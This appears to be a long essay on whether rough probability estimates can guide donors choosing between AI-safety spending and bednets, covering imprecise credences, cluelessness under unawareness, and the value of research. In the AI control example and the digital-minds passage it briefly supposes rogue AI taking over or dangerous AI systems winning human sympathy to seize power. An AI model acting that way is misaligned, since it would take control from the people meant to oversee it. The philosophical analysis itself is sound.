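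In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020), Lewis gives the example of a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan, which five more hours of work would probably move by six percentage points. For very small probabilities, the statement needs more care. If someone says one in 100,000 and expects to move tenfold in either direction, they can't think the two directions equally likely. Their present credence has to equal the average of the credences they might end up with, so if *q* is the chance of moving up,

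10q + 0.1(1 − q) = 1

and *q* is 1/11. They must think a fall to one in a million ten times as likely as a rise to one in 10,000. Anyone who thinks both equally likely should already be saying about one in 20,000.

Lewis's main evidence that rough numbers are worth having comes from forecasting. On 16 December 2017, the site Good Judgement Open asked whether any other European Union country would, by the end of 2018, schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone. That depended on politics in 27 countries, about which Lewis knew little. Lewis answered 10% the next day without research, and no country scheduled one. Lewis's Brier score was 0.02, and the median forecaster's was 0.019. Across all Lewis's forecasts the average was about 0.23, better than the median forecaster's 0.32 on the same questions. (The site adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the usual score,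 so always answering 50% would score 0.5.) An even-money bet against a referendum was a very good bet, but somebody who had started with a range of 5% to 60% could not have said that it was worth taking.

This is good evidence that quick guesses about ordinary politics beat chance. It also counts against very wide ranges, though a range of 2% to 20% would have supported the same bet. But the evidence is of little use for judging tiny probabilities, because the Brier score is almost the same whether someone gives a rare event one in 1,000 or one in 10 million. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction from AI, changing the format and examples lowered their median answer 600,000-fold. Lewis argues that questions about the distant future differ from political ones only in degree, since both require long chains of uncertain inference. That may be true,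 but political forecasters can learn from their mistakes within a year or so.

Lewis also argues that precise numbers are more accurate. In forecasting research, sorting people's probabilities into seven broad bands made even mediocre forecasters less accurate. Rounding 12% down to 10% also introduces an error of a sixth, which carries into every later step of a calculation. But estimates of risk reduction may be wrong by a factor of 1,000, so an error that small hardly matters. Readers most need to know how many orders of magnitude the estimate might be off by.

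### Can a range learn from evidence?

People with imprecise credences represent a belief as a set of probabilities and update each one separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the new belief is the set of all the updated probabilities. This causes a problem if the initial set is too inclusive.

Suppose someone wants to know how often a type of machine fails and allows every possible prior. Their range will stay at 0–100% however much evidence arrives. If they watch 100 machines and none fails, a person who began by expecting 99.9% of machines to fail, with as much conviction as if they had already watched 11,000, would still expect 99% to fail. That prior is in the set, so 99% stays in the range. After a million machines without a failure, an even stronger prior would still keep 99% in the range.

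A model that the statistician Peter Walley published in 1996, the imprecise Dirichlet model, avoids this by limiting how stubborn the priors can be. It admits every starting expectation from 0 to 100%, but gives each of them only as much weight as *s* imaginary trials. If *n* events then occur in *N* real trials, the range runs

from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s)

Walley suggested setting *s* at 1 or 2. With *s* = 2, the results are as follows.

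| Trials | Events | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0–100% |
| 10 | 0 | 0–17% |
| 100 | 0 | 0–2% |
| 100 | 5 | 4.9–6.9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.0–5.2% |

Both people start at 0–100%, so you can tell them apart only by how they respond to evidence. The width of Walley's range is *s*/(*N* + *s*), which shrinks towards zero as the trials accumulate if *s* has a limit, but stays at 100% for every *N* if *s* can be as large as anyone likes. This gives a formal way to distinguish arbitrary estimates from uncertain ones. An estimate is arbitrary if, for any other number, some permitted prior would lead to that number on the same evidence. It is merely uncertain if the evidence has moved every permitted prior away from some values.

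If the event has never happened, though, more trials lower only the top of Walley's range. After 100 trials without an event, 10% is outside the range, but 1% and one in a million are still inside. Humanity's survival record likewise puts a tight upper limit on the risk of natural extinction but no lower limit above zero. If each of humanity's 200,000 years counts as a trial, the model gives an annual risk between zero and one in 100,000. The top of that range is close to the limit of one in 87,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived by a different method.

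No trials have measured what share of AI risk $1 billion would remove. Walley's model would therefore leave the range at 0–100%, and it can't represent the possibility that the spending does harm. Any narrower range has to come from arguments, such as the argument that a neglected field probably contains some useful work to fund. How far an argument narrows the range depends on which priors one includes. Lewis worries that a few priors mildly resistant to evidence would be enough to prevent a verdict forever. For example, even if a systematic review found that malaria nets increase the population, somebody could reasonably include a prior that gives systematic reviews little weight.

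Evidence about a single event also tends to shift a range without narrowing it in orders of magnitude. If the evidence multiplies all the odds in the range by ten, the ratio of the highest odds to the lowest stays the same.

### Turning down a sure gain

Elga's objection to imprecise credences uses two bets, which Mogensen also discusses. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you bet A, which pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains. Immediately afterwards they offer you bet B, which pays $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it stays dry. If you accept both, you gain $5 whatever the weather. If *p* is the probability of rain, the expected gains are

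bet A: 15 − 25p

bet B: 25p − 10

At 80%, bet A loses $5 on average, and at 10%, bet B loses $7.50. Each bet is therefore worse than refusing at some probability in your set, so the maximality rule permits you to refuse A and then refuse B. But taking both would have earned you a certain $5, and you could have known this in advance. Nobody with a single probability would refuse both, because bet A is worth taking whenever *p* is below 60% and bet B whenever it is above 40%.

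One reply is that you should choose a plan for both bets together. Accepting both beats refusing both on every probability, so the maximality rule forbids refusing both when you choose this way. But once you have refused bet A, you face bet B on its own, and the rule permits you to refuse that as well. To forbid this, we would have to say that what you may do now depends on your earlier choices, which Carr notes is controversial. Alternatively, we could accept that a series of individually rational choices can be irrational as a whole. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the objection fails if we treat imprecise credences as a case of vagueness, like that of the word "bald".

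The objection counts more against the maximality rule than against believing a range. Someone who believes a range but judges every plan by its worst expected value would accept both bets, if they think ahead. A foundation could make the gambler's mistake when considering two grants, one of which does good only if AI progresses quickly and the other only if it progresses slowly. If it assesses them separately, it may reject both, even though together they are certain to help. It can avoid this by assessing its grants as a portfolio.

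### Where should the range end?

Carr argues that the charge of arbitrariness applies to ranges too. If nothing in the toothpaste example justifies 44% over 45%, nothing justifies a range of 20–80% over one of 20–80.001% either. A defender of ranges could reply that many ranges are permissible, but a defender of single numbers could say the same about single numbers. Or the defender of ranges could say that people should use 0–100% whenever they don't know the objective chances, but people hardly ever know those, so they would have no definite opinion about almost anything.

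A more natural reply is that the range has no sharp edges. Probabilities near the middle fit the evidence well, and those further out fit it gradually less well. One could represent this by giving each probability a weight. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* explores a related idea, that a set of probabilities might support a verdict to some degree even when not every probability in the set supports it. But Carr argues that such weights are just a person's credences about which probabilities are rational. Averaging the probabilities with those weights gives a single number, so the range is only a more complicated way to describe an ordinary credence.

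Carr allows that the evidence may not settle which credence is right. Suppose you promise someone £100 if they wear neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and they turn up in trousers that are borderline neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether you owe them the money, but it doesn't follow that you should make it indeterminate whether you have paid them. Similarly, unclear evidence might leave it indeterminate which precise credence you should have, without requiring you to have an indeterminate credence.

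Carr is right that no exact endpoint can be justified for a range, but how much this matters depends on how far the endpoint could reasonably move. In Walley's model, choosing *s* = 1 instead of 2 lowers the upper end after 100 uneventful trials from 2% to 1%. That choice is arbitrary only within a factor of about two, which would change few decisions. The lower end of a range for the effect of AI spending could move by several orders of magnitude, and whether that spending is a better use of money than bednets may depend on where someone sets it.

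Defenders of ranges can also argue that a range at least avoids false precision. Suppose someone thinks $1 billion would lower existential risk by one in 10 million, one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, and gives these equal weight. The average is about one in 4,500, and nine-tenths of it comes from the highest value. Readers given only the average couldn't tell that four of the five possibilities were lower, and readers given only the range couldn't tell whether its top was a serious possibility or a remote one, so it would be better to report the average and the spread together. Doing so publicly seems to do little harm. According to AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, people who see numerical uncertainty become less confident in the number but don't lose trust in its source.

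### Does every reasonable range favor AI spending?

Greaves and MacAskill take no position on whether rational credences can be imprecise, meaning sets of probabilities rather than single ones. They argue that imprecision wouldn't matter, because no reasonable set contains a probability that implies AI spending saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. They concede that this is less clear than their claim that 0.001 would be an unreasonable best guess.

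"The Case for Strong Longtermism" claims that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. This is much stronger than rejecting 0.001 as a best guess, because it requires showing that nobody could reasonably take that value seriously, not just that other values are more plausible. The set must also exclude everything below 0.025 lives per $100, the paper's figure for bednets. On the paper's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, every probability in the set must therefore imply that $1 billion reduces existential risk by at least one in 400 million. On its main estimate of 10²⁴ lives, almost any positive reduction is enough.

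If even one probability in the range makes the spending as likely to do harm as good, then the spending is not better on every probability in the range, however large the future is. The table uses the earlier case, in which $1 billion either removes 1% of the risk from AI or adds 1% to it, and assumes a baseline risk of 0.1% and 10¹⁴ future lives.

| Chance that the spending helps | Expected lives saved per $100 |
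|---|---|
| 45% | −10 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 52% | 4 |
| 55% | 10 |

Someone whose best guess is 52% should fund AI safety, since four lives is 160 times the figure for bednets. Someone whose credence ranges from 45% to 55% can't say whether the spending is better than bednets, or even better than nothing. Yet the two may have read the same research and feel equally unsure. The first person's confident verdict would also reverse if their best guess fell only slightly, to 50.01%.

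If Greaves and MacAskill are right that safety work is more likely to succeed than to backfire, every reasonable set of probabilities excludes 50%, and both people should fund AI safety. But that conclusion requires the claim to be more than Greaves and MacAskill's own best guess. A set that also allowed for consequences nobody has thought of would presumably be wider.

Even if the critic is right about this, that wouldn't show that the donor should buy bednets. Greaves and MacAskill left the long-run effects of nets out of their comparison, and Mogensen argues that those effects could also be good or bad. If the probability functions in a reasonable set disagree about which option is better, the maximality rule permits the donor to choose either.

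## Do unforeseen consequences make the estimates arbitrary after all?

A donor can weigh only the consequences they have thought of, but some possible results of a grant have never occurred to anybody. People have thought of others only in broad terms, such as "humans settle space", which covers both wonderful and terrible futures. Philosophers call this problem unawareness.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that it leaves impartial altruists, who care equally about everyone wherever and whenever they live, without a reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises:

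1. To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A fits a sensible rule of thumb.
2. If you understand the consequences too coarsely, you have no reason to expect A's value to be higher than B's, lower or the same. You then can't rank the two.
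3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified, on impartial grounds, in preferring AI safety to bednets or to doing nothing. The word "expect" is deliberately loose here and covers any rough weighing of reasons. People can still act on honesty, compassion or love for their families, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. Everyone has to choose something, but that doesn't give anyone an impartial reason for what they choose.

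### The same fall in risk can do good or harm

DiGiovanni credits Anni Leskelä with distinguishing two ways an intervention can fail. First, it may not lower the risk, or its side effects may outweigh the benefit, as when safety work backfires. Second, it may lower the risk as planned, but the resulting world may be no better. The second failure is possible even if everyone agrees on how much the risk falls.

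DiGiovanni's example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems in check even if they have harmful aims. The table shows two of the cases, with values on a made-up scale.

| Long-run future | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value, case 1 | Value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI settles space | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
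| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Change in expected value** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The research makes a rogue AI takeover two percentage points less likely in both cases, but it does good in one and harm in the other. The cases differ only in how good a future under benevolent humans would be. DiGiovanni thinks that humans might be more stubborn about philosophy or less cooperative than AI systems, and that nobody can say how much this matters. DiGiovanni admits that the numbers come "out of thin air" and intends them to show that nothing narrows them down.

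A critic can still question the numbers. In this example, the research breaks even when a future under benevolent humans is worth 1.42, twice as much as one under rogue AI. The threshold is so high because only half of the prevented takeovers lead to benevolent human rule, and most of the rest lead to "anything else", which is worth nothing. If all the prevented takeovers led to benevolent human rule, the threshold would be 0.7. Case 2 also requires that well-meaning people would create a future less than a third as good as the one rogue AI would create after disempowering them. Someone who finds that unreasonable can leave Case 2 out of their set, and DiGiovanni's argument gives them little reason to include it beyond the general difficulty of imagining either future.

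### Putting the unknown in one box

Greaves and MacAskill anticipated this problem with the example of a longtermist in the Middle Ages who tries to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never thinks of the benefits of science. They accept that we may be in a similar position, but see it as much like ordinary ignorance, in which a person who lacks a crucial fact can still act rationally on what they know. The donor can put everything they haven't thought of into a single catch-all possibility, and give it a probability and a value like any other.

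Suppose the foreseen effects of a grant are worth 100 lives, and there is a 10% chance that something unforeseen will determine the result instead. If the catch-all is worth *v* lives, the expected value of the grant is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × v

The grant does good on average as long as *v* is above −900. If *v* could reasonably be anything from −2,000 to 2,000, the grant's average effect could be anything from a loss of 110 lives to a gain of 290. Including the catch-all gives *v* a place in the calculation but does not determine its value.

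DiGiovanni argues that the outcomes we have thought of are a poor guide to *v* because they are a biased sample. People eager to act tend to think of reasons their plans will work, while cautious people tend to think of ways the plans could go wrong. The outcomes people think of also depend on what they happen to read and whom they talk to. Dividing the catch-all into smaller categories doesn't help much. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future already produce 1,024 categories, and each still contains good and bad cases.

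Evidence could narrow *v* a little. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people have often discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions, to see which work best. But methods that succeed in those fields might not work for forecasts about a civilisation that has settled space.

### Why the unknowns may not cancel

One might set *v* to zero on the grounds that unforeseen harms and benefits are equally likely. MacAskill takes this view of the effects any action has on who will be born over the coming thousands of years. These effects may do great harm, but they may also do more good than expected, and in his view the two possibilities cancel out.

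DiGiovanni objects that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall isn't the same as believing that they cancel out. Someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds might realise that the campaign could help dangerous AI systems win human sympathy and take over. This discovery should also change their view of the effects they still haven't thought of, and it would be surprising if it gave them equally strong reasons for optimism and pessimism about those effects.

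But a balance may exist today even if a discovery would upset it. Before a coin toss, heads has a probability of 50%, although everyone knows that it will soon be 0% or 100%. DiGiovanni therefore needs a stronger claim, that we already have reasons on both sides and can't tell how much weight each deserves. One reader, Robi Rahman, replied that if we know our estimates are biased in some direction, we should correct them. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence suggests biases in several directions and that their net effect is unclear.

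If that is right, a small amount of favourable evidence won't settle the matter. For the donor whose credence that AI spending helps runs from 45% to 55%, $100 saves anywhere from −10 to 10 lives in expectation. If a new study added one life to every value in that range, it would run from −9 to 11, and the donor still couldn't say whether the spending does good. Someone who had started with a single best guess of zero would now expect $100 to save one life, forty times the figure for bednets.

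### A coin toss that beats a safe grant

*Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred 2026) invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, offering $7,000 in ordinary prizes and up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive objection. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that the judges received 76 essays and awarded none of the $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This isn't strong evidence that the argument is sound, because the three judges were DiGiovanni; Jesse Clifton, who had supplied some of the argument's key points; and Mogensen, who had reached a similar conclusion about charities.

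Elliott Thornley won first prize for showing that the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. The earlier example of three grants illustrates this. The table gives the expected number of lives saved under each of the two probability functions in the donor's set.

| Choice | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 10 | 0 |
| Grant B | 0 | 10 |
| Grant C | 4 | 4 |
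| Toss a coin: A on heads, B on tails | 5 | 5 |

The maximality rule permits C if A and B are the only alternatives, because neither beats it on both functions. But the coin toss saves five lives in expectation on each function (half of ten plus half of zero). This beats C on both, so the donor has a justified preference for the coin toss over C. More generally, Thornley shows that, under standard assumptions, if an action isn't the best on any function in the set, some lottery over the other actions beats it on all of them.

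Clifton isn't sure that anyone has to prefer the lottery. The donor knows before tossing the coin that they will end up with either A or B, and will then have no reason to prefer that grant to C. A funder can often avoid this problem by splitting the money, though someone choosing a career can't split their time between options so easily. If half the money does half the good, giving equal amounts to A and B also saves five lives on both functions.

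It is less clear that real choices resemble the table. If we add a third function on which A and B each lose ten lives and C still saves four, the coin toss also loses ten lives on that function, and no option beats C on all three. Anyone who thinks most ambitious interventions might backfire will have functions like this in their set.

Thornley finds actions that are never best by comparing them with close variants. A $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is the best choice only if it does more good than either $4.99 or $5.01, and it is hard to see how reflection alone could lead anyone to think so. A critic can reply that a cent makes no difference, in which case $5 might still tie for best. Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one function, such as the function you would use if forced to give numbers. A donor who follows this advice is almost back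 to acting on a best guess.

Clifton calls this "a very thin form of support". Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice on one function and a terrible one on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development. Clifton wouldn't let such a recommendation override other plausible moral views. Thornley's rule also doesn't favour AI safety in particular, since work that speeds up AI could be uniquely best on some function too.

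### Preferring an action to some degree

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which tied for second place, Magnus Vinding objects, as Lewis does, that a single conflicting probability can block a verdict under the maximality rule. Suppose a group of people face torture for life, and you can take an action that might prevent all of it but might, at worst, add a nanosecond. The rule leaves you with no preference. If new evidence ruled out the extra nanosecond, you would suddenly have a full preference for acting, although almost nothing had changed.

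Vinding thinks justification should come in degrees. One illustration scores the degree to which an action is better than doing nothing. If the action's expected value could be positive or negative, the score is the midpoint of its range divided by half the range's width. A range from −1 to 100 scores 49.5 ÷ 50.5, or 0.98 out of a possible 1. The donor whose credence runs from 45% to 55% has a range of −10 to 10 lives per $100, which scores zero. If the credence ran from 48% to 58%, the range would be −4 to 16 and the score 0.6.

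Moving the range by three percentage points therefore turns no support into fairly strong support. Clifton suspects that a real person's range has such blurred edges that the person couldn't say whether one action was better than another, even to some degree. Mogensen objects that the maximality rule is used to decide a yes-or-no question, whether to prefer A to B, and isn't sure how a matter of degree could answer it.

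Clifton also objects that adding the same thing to two actions can reverse their ranking by midpoint. Vinding gives an example with four probability functions, where *Z* stands for background events that neither action affects.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
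| A + Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B + Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

B has the higher midpoint instead of A once *Z* is included. Vinding replies that this may be acceptable, because we are comparing total outcomes and *Z* is part of the total. But a donor's ranking of two grants could then depend on events in a distant galaxy that neither grant will influence. That is hard to accept in a measure of which grant does more good. Vinding offers the formula only as a simple example, and a better one might avoid the problem.

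Vinding would invest in research that improves our estimates, and build up money and skilled people that later altruists can use as they learn more. DiGiovanni doubts that this avoids the problem, since those resources could also have large unintended effects. Vinding accepts that they could, but denies that this cancels every reason for building them up.

### Would the argument stop us eating lunch?

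Michael Dickens, whose essay made the judges' shortlist, defends acting on a best guess. He thinks DiGiovanni's argument proves too much, since people eat sandwiches without having listed all the ways a sandwich could kill them. Like Lewis, Dickens thinks the far future differs from next year's politics only in degree, and he sees no point at which guesses become worthless. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, so a judgement needn't be arbitrary just because nobody can spell out the reasons.

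DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. We know a lot about how food affects the body and have eaten many sandwiches safely, so every reasonable way of filling the gaps in our knowledge gives the same answer. We have neither kind of support when we compare effects on the whole future. DiGiovanni draws the line where the comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill those gaps. The complaint is that donors have no better reason for one ranking than for the opposite one, not that they lack a formal proof. The mathematicians example may even help DiGiovanni, because later proofs have shown that mathematicians' intuitions deserve some trust, while nobody has been able to check intuitions about the far future.

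This reply defends the decision to eat lunch only if you eat because you are hungry. If you judge lunch by all its effects on everyone who will ever live, you are in the same position as the donor. DiGiovanni told a reader that we are probably clueless at present about how any two actions compare impartially. That includes giving to bednets, so a critic can't use the argument to show that money should move from AI safety to malaria. A donor can still choose bednets out of compassion for children alive today, but Greaves and MacAskill were not comparing the options on that basis.

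*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) likens the worry to radical scepticism, the view that we can't know there is an external world. If people could believe only what they could prove to a sceptic, they would believe almost nothing. Some philosophers similarly find it obvious that certain actions are impartially better than others, and conclude that one of DiGiovanni's premises must be false. DiGiovanni answers that nobody perceives the total value of an action directly. We have to work it out from the consequences, so we can be only as confident about the total as our understanding of those consequences allows.

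That is a fair answer to someone who relies on the verdict alone. It is less persuasive against someone who has reasons for the verdict, such as that people who care about others are more likely than uncaring machines to create a good future. DiGiovanni would say that other considerations might outweigh this one. But it is a judgement that they might outweigh it by enough for every reasonable range of estimates to include both positive and negative values, and DiGiovanni has no more direct evidence for that judgement than Greaves and MacAskill have for theirs.

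### Deciding on the effects one can assess

Another response is to leave the unknown effects out of the decision. Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, argues that we can coherently do this by preferring simple, robust arguments to complicated ones. DiGiovanni replies that this makes sense only if the complicated effects are small or cancel out, which brings back the earlier dispute.

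Bracketing is a more formal version of the idea. The donor sets aside the consequences they are clueless about and decides based on the rest. In the bottom-up version, they consider each affected person separately and count only those for whom one option is clearly better. In the top-down version, they look for the largest group for which they can tell which option is better overall. The two versions can disagree. Suppose a policy would certainly harm Ann and would benefit a thousand other people taken together, but nobody can tell whether it would help or harm any one of them. Bottom-up bracketing counts only Ann and rejects the policy, while top-down bracketing accepts it.

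The other essay that shared second place, published under the name Impartial Partially, defends the bottom-up version, arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people. DiGiovanni found this persuasive but doubts it would settle many real decisions. Bednets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody knows how those effects balance. Mogensen adds that the verdict may depend on how we identify people who don't exist yet. If we give a name to whoever would be well off under option B, then option A is certainly worse for the person with that name. DiGiovanni also thinks any division of consequences into those we can assess and those we can't will be somewhat arbitrary.

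Bracketing tends to favour near-term causes, but it needn't rule out work on existential risk, since a catastrophe could kill everyone now alive. A donor might set aside all later generations and accept Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $1 billion lowers the risk from AI by one in 100,000. If every such catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the spending would save 80,000 lives on average, or 0.008 per $100, about a third of the figure for bednets. If the true reduction were four times larger, AI spending would save more lives than bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future, it would beat bednets even if the reduction were a trillion times smaller. A donor who leaves out the far future therefore needs a much more accurate estimate of risk reduction than one who counts it.

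## What does the distinction change in a decision?

If the critics are right that the claim that $1 billion would lower existential risk by one in 100,000 is arbitrary, that estimate gives a donor no reason to fund AI safety. But the donor has no reason to treat the effect as zero either, because zero or one in a trillion would be just as arbitrary. The donor has to decide without the estimate, on other grounds such as compassion for people alive today or a rule that doesn't use probabilities. Similarly, an official who dismisses a 10% forecast as guesswork can't conclude that the risk is negligible, because that would also be a guess.

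An uncertain estimate can be more useful than an arbitrary one, because a decision seldom depends on the exact figure. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20% doesn't need to know whether it is 40% or 90%.

### How large does the reduction have to be?

On Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.025 lives per $100, bednets save 250,000 lives per $1 billion. To do as much good, $1 billion spent on existential risk must save as many lives in expectation:

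reduction needed = 250,000 ÷ lives at stake

| Lives at stake | Reduction needed from $1 billion | Does one in 100,000 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | Yes, 40 trillion times over |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Yes, 4,000 times over |
| 4 × 10¹⁰ (if risk stays at 20% per century) | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes, but only just |
| 8 × 10⁹ (people alive today) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | No, it is a third of what is needed |

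Suppose the evidence and arguments support estimates of the risk reduction from one in 10 million to one in 1,000. A donor who thinks 10¹⁴ lives are at stake can still decide despite this wide range, because even the lowest estimate is 40 times the reduction they need. A donor who counts only people alive today can't, because the range runs from 1/300 of what they need to 30 times what they need. How useful the range is therefore depends on how many lives a donor counts, even when donors agree about all the evidence.

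An uncertain estimate can also be a decisive reason not to spend. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion to find the remaining large asteroids would lower extinction risk by about 3 × 10⁻¹². For someone who counts only present people, that is ten million times too little to match bednets. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 100,000, bednets would still be the better choice.

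The threshold also depends on what the spending is compared with. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so by that standard $1 billion has to save only 100 lives. If the government counts only the 340 million people in the United States, the spending has to reduce the risk by about 3 × 10⁻⁷. A reduction of one in 100,000 would save 3,400 of them in expectation, 34 times the number required. So a critic who shows that AI safety saves fewer present lives per dollar than bednets hasn't shown that a government should refuse to pay for it.

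All this assumes that the supported values don't include a real possibility that the spending raises the risk.

### Is a 1% chance of a vast future enough?

The number of lives at stake is also uncertain. Like the critic of Thorstad discussed earlier, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that people who argue like this often haven't earned the 1%. The vast future usually depends on the hypothesis that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will soon end. Thorstad splits the strong versions of this into four claims:

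1. Existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10–20% this century.
2. It will fall sharply within a few centuries.
3. It will fall by four or five orders of magnitude.
4. It will then stay low, without exception, for a million years or even a billion.

Thorstad finds it far from obvious that all four together deserve a probability anywhere near 1%. People can invent any number of stories about the far future, and at most a hundred incompatible ones can have a probability of 1% or more. For example, Thorstad imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This resembles an old objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The objection is that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers,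 so we have to ask which god is more likely.

Chappell replied in the comments that the 1% was only an illustration. Thorstad had argued in an earlier paper that the case for the time of perils was inconclusive. Chappell's logical point was that a hypothesis can make the stakes high even if the case for it is inconclusive or it is probably false. Chappell also finds the carols far less credible than the time of perils.

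Chappell is right about the logic, but whether 1% is enough depends on the estimate of risk reduction. If $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, it narrowly beats bednets even if the danger never ends. If it lowers the risk by only one in 10 million, 1% is too low, because the donor needs a credence of about 2.5% in a future of 10¹⁴ lives. To reach 2.5%, they would have to give Thorstad's four claims an average probability of 40%, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true. For a future of 10¹⁸ lives, a credence of one in 400,000 would be enough, but the donor would also have to believe in something like digital minds or space settlement. These numbers give people something specific to dispute, which "non-negligible" does not.

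Thorstad adds that each appeal to a small probability greatly reduces the expected value of the spending. On the restricted estimate, the spending is 4,000 times as good as bednets. If that result depends on a claim with a 1% chance of being true, and the spending is otherwise worthless, the advantage falls to 40-fold. If it depends on two such claims, and they are independent, bednets do more good. On the main estimate, the spending would still do better than bednets after six such claims, but that estimate already includes some allowance for how unlikely space settlement may be.

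Small probabilities are a bigger problem for people who think we should ignore probabilities below some cutoff. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They compare saving a thousand lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Thorstad reports cutoffs of about 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from the mathematician Émile Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton.

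Greaves and MacAskill answer that society's chance of making a difference, one in 100,000, isn't that small. Cyclists sensibly wear helmets to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. They concede that the case is less clear for individuals. A $10,000 gift would have about a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting catastrophe, and a $100 gift one in a trillion, which is far below Borel's cutoff though still above Monton's. But applying a cutoff to each gift has the odd result that ten million people could each refuse to give $100 because their own chance was too small to matter, although together they would have had a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

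### When is it worth finding out more?

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Chappell draws the more modest conclusion from the 1% that if there is even that much chance that we will build technology within a decade that we can't be confident of surviving, we should urgently investigate it and take precautions. One commenter replied that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade was well below 1%, because existing AI wasn't leading towards it. AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected, which counts heavily against that claim. The commenter also argued that nobody can do useful safety research on technology that doesn't exist yet. This is a better objection to precautions than to investigation, since whether anything would help is one of the things to investigate.

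The value of an investigation depends on whether it could change a decision. Suppose a funder can choose option A, which saves 200 lives for certain, or option B, which saves 1,000 lives if it works and none if it doesn't. The funder's credence that B works is 15%, so B saves 150 lives on average and A is better.

Before choosing, the funder could commission a study. It has a 30% chance of raising the credence to 50%, and otherwise lowers it to zero. (The average of the possible results is still 15%.)

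| Result of the study | Chance | Better option | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence rises to 50% | 30% | B | 500 |
| Credence falls to zero | 70% | A | 200 |

With the study, the funder saves 0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 200 = 290 lives on average, which is 90 more than the 200 saved without it. If saving a life elsewhere costs $4,000, the funder should be willing to pay up to $360,000 for the study.

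B beats A only if the credence is above 20%, so research is useful to this decision only if it could move the credence across that threshold. A study that could only move it to 11% or 19% would be as useless here as one that couldn't move it at all. Research therefore isn't justified just because more evidence would move a credence a lot.

The same method applies to AI spending. Suppose a donor with $1 billion counts only people alive today, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the money would lower the risk by one in 10,000 and a 90% chance that it would do nothing. The average reduction is one in 100,000, or 80,000 lives, so the donor should buy bednets instead and save 250,000. If a study could show which possibility was true, the donor would save 800,000 lives by funding AI work if it lowered the risk, and 250,000 by buying bednets if it didn't, for an average of 305,000. The study would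 therefore be worth 55,000 lives, or about $220 million at the bednet price per life.

A donor who expects 10¹⁴ future lives would already choose AI safety, but the study could still change their decision. If it showed that the money would do nothing, they would switch to bednets and save 250,000 lives. The study would be irrelevant to their choice only if every possible result were above their threshold.

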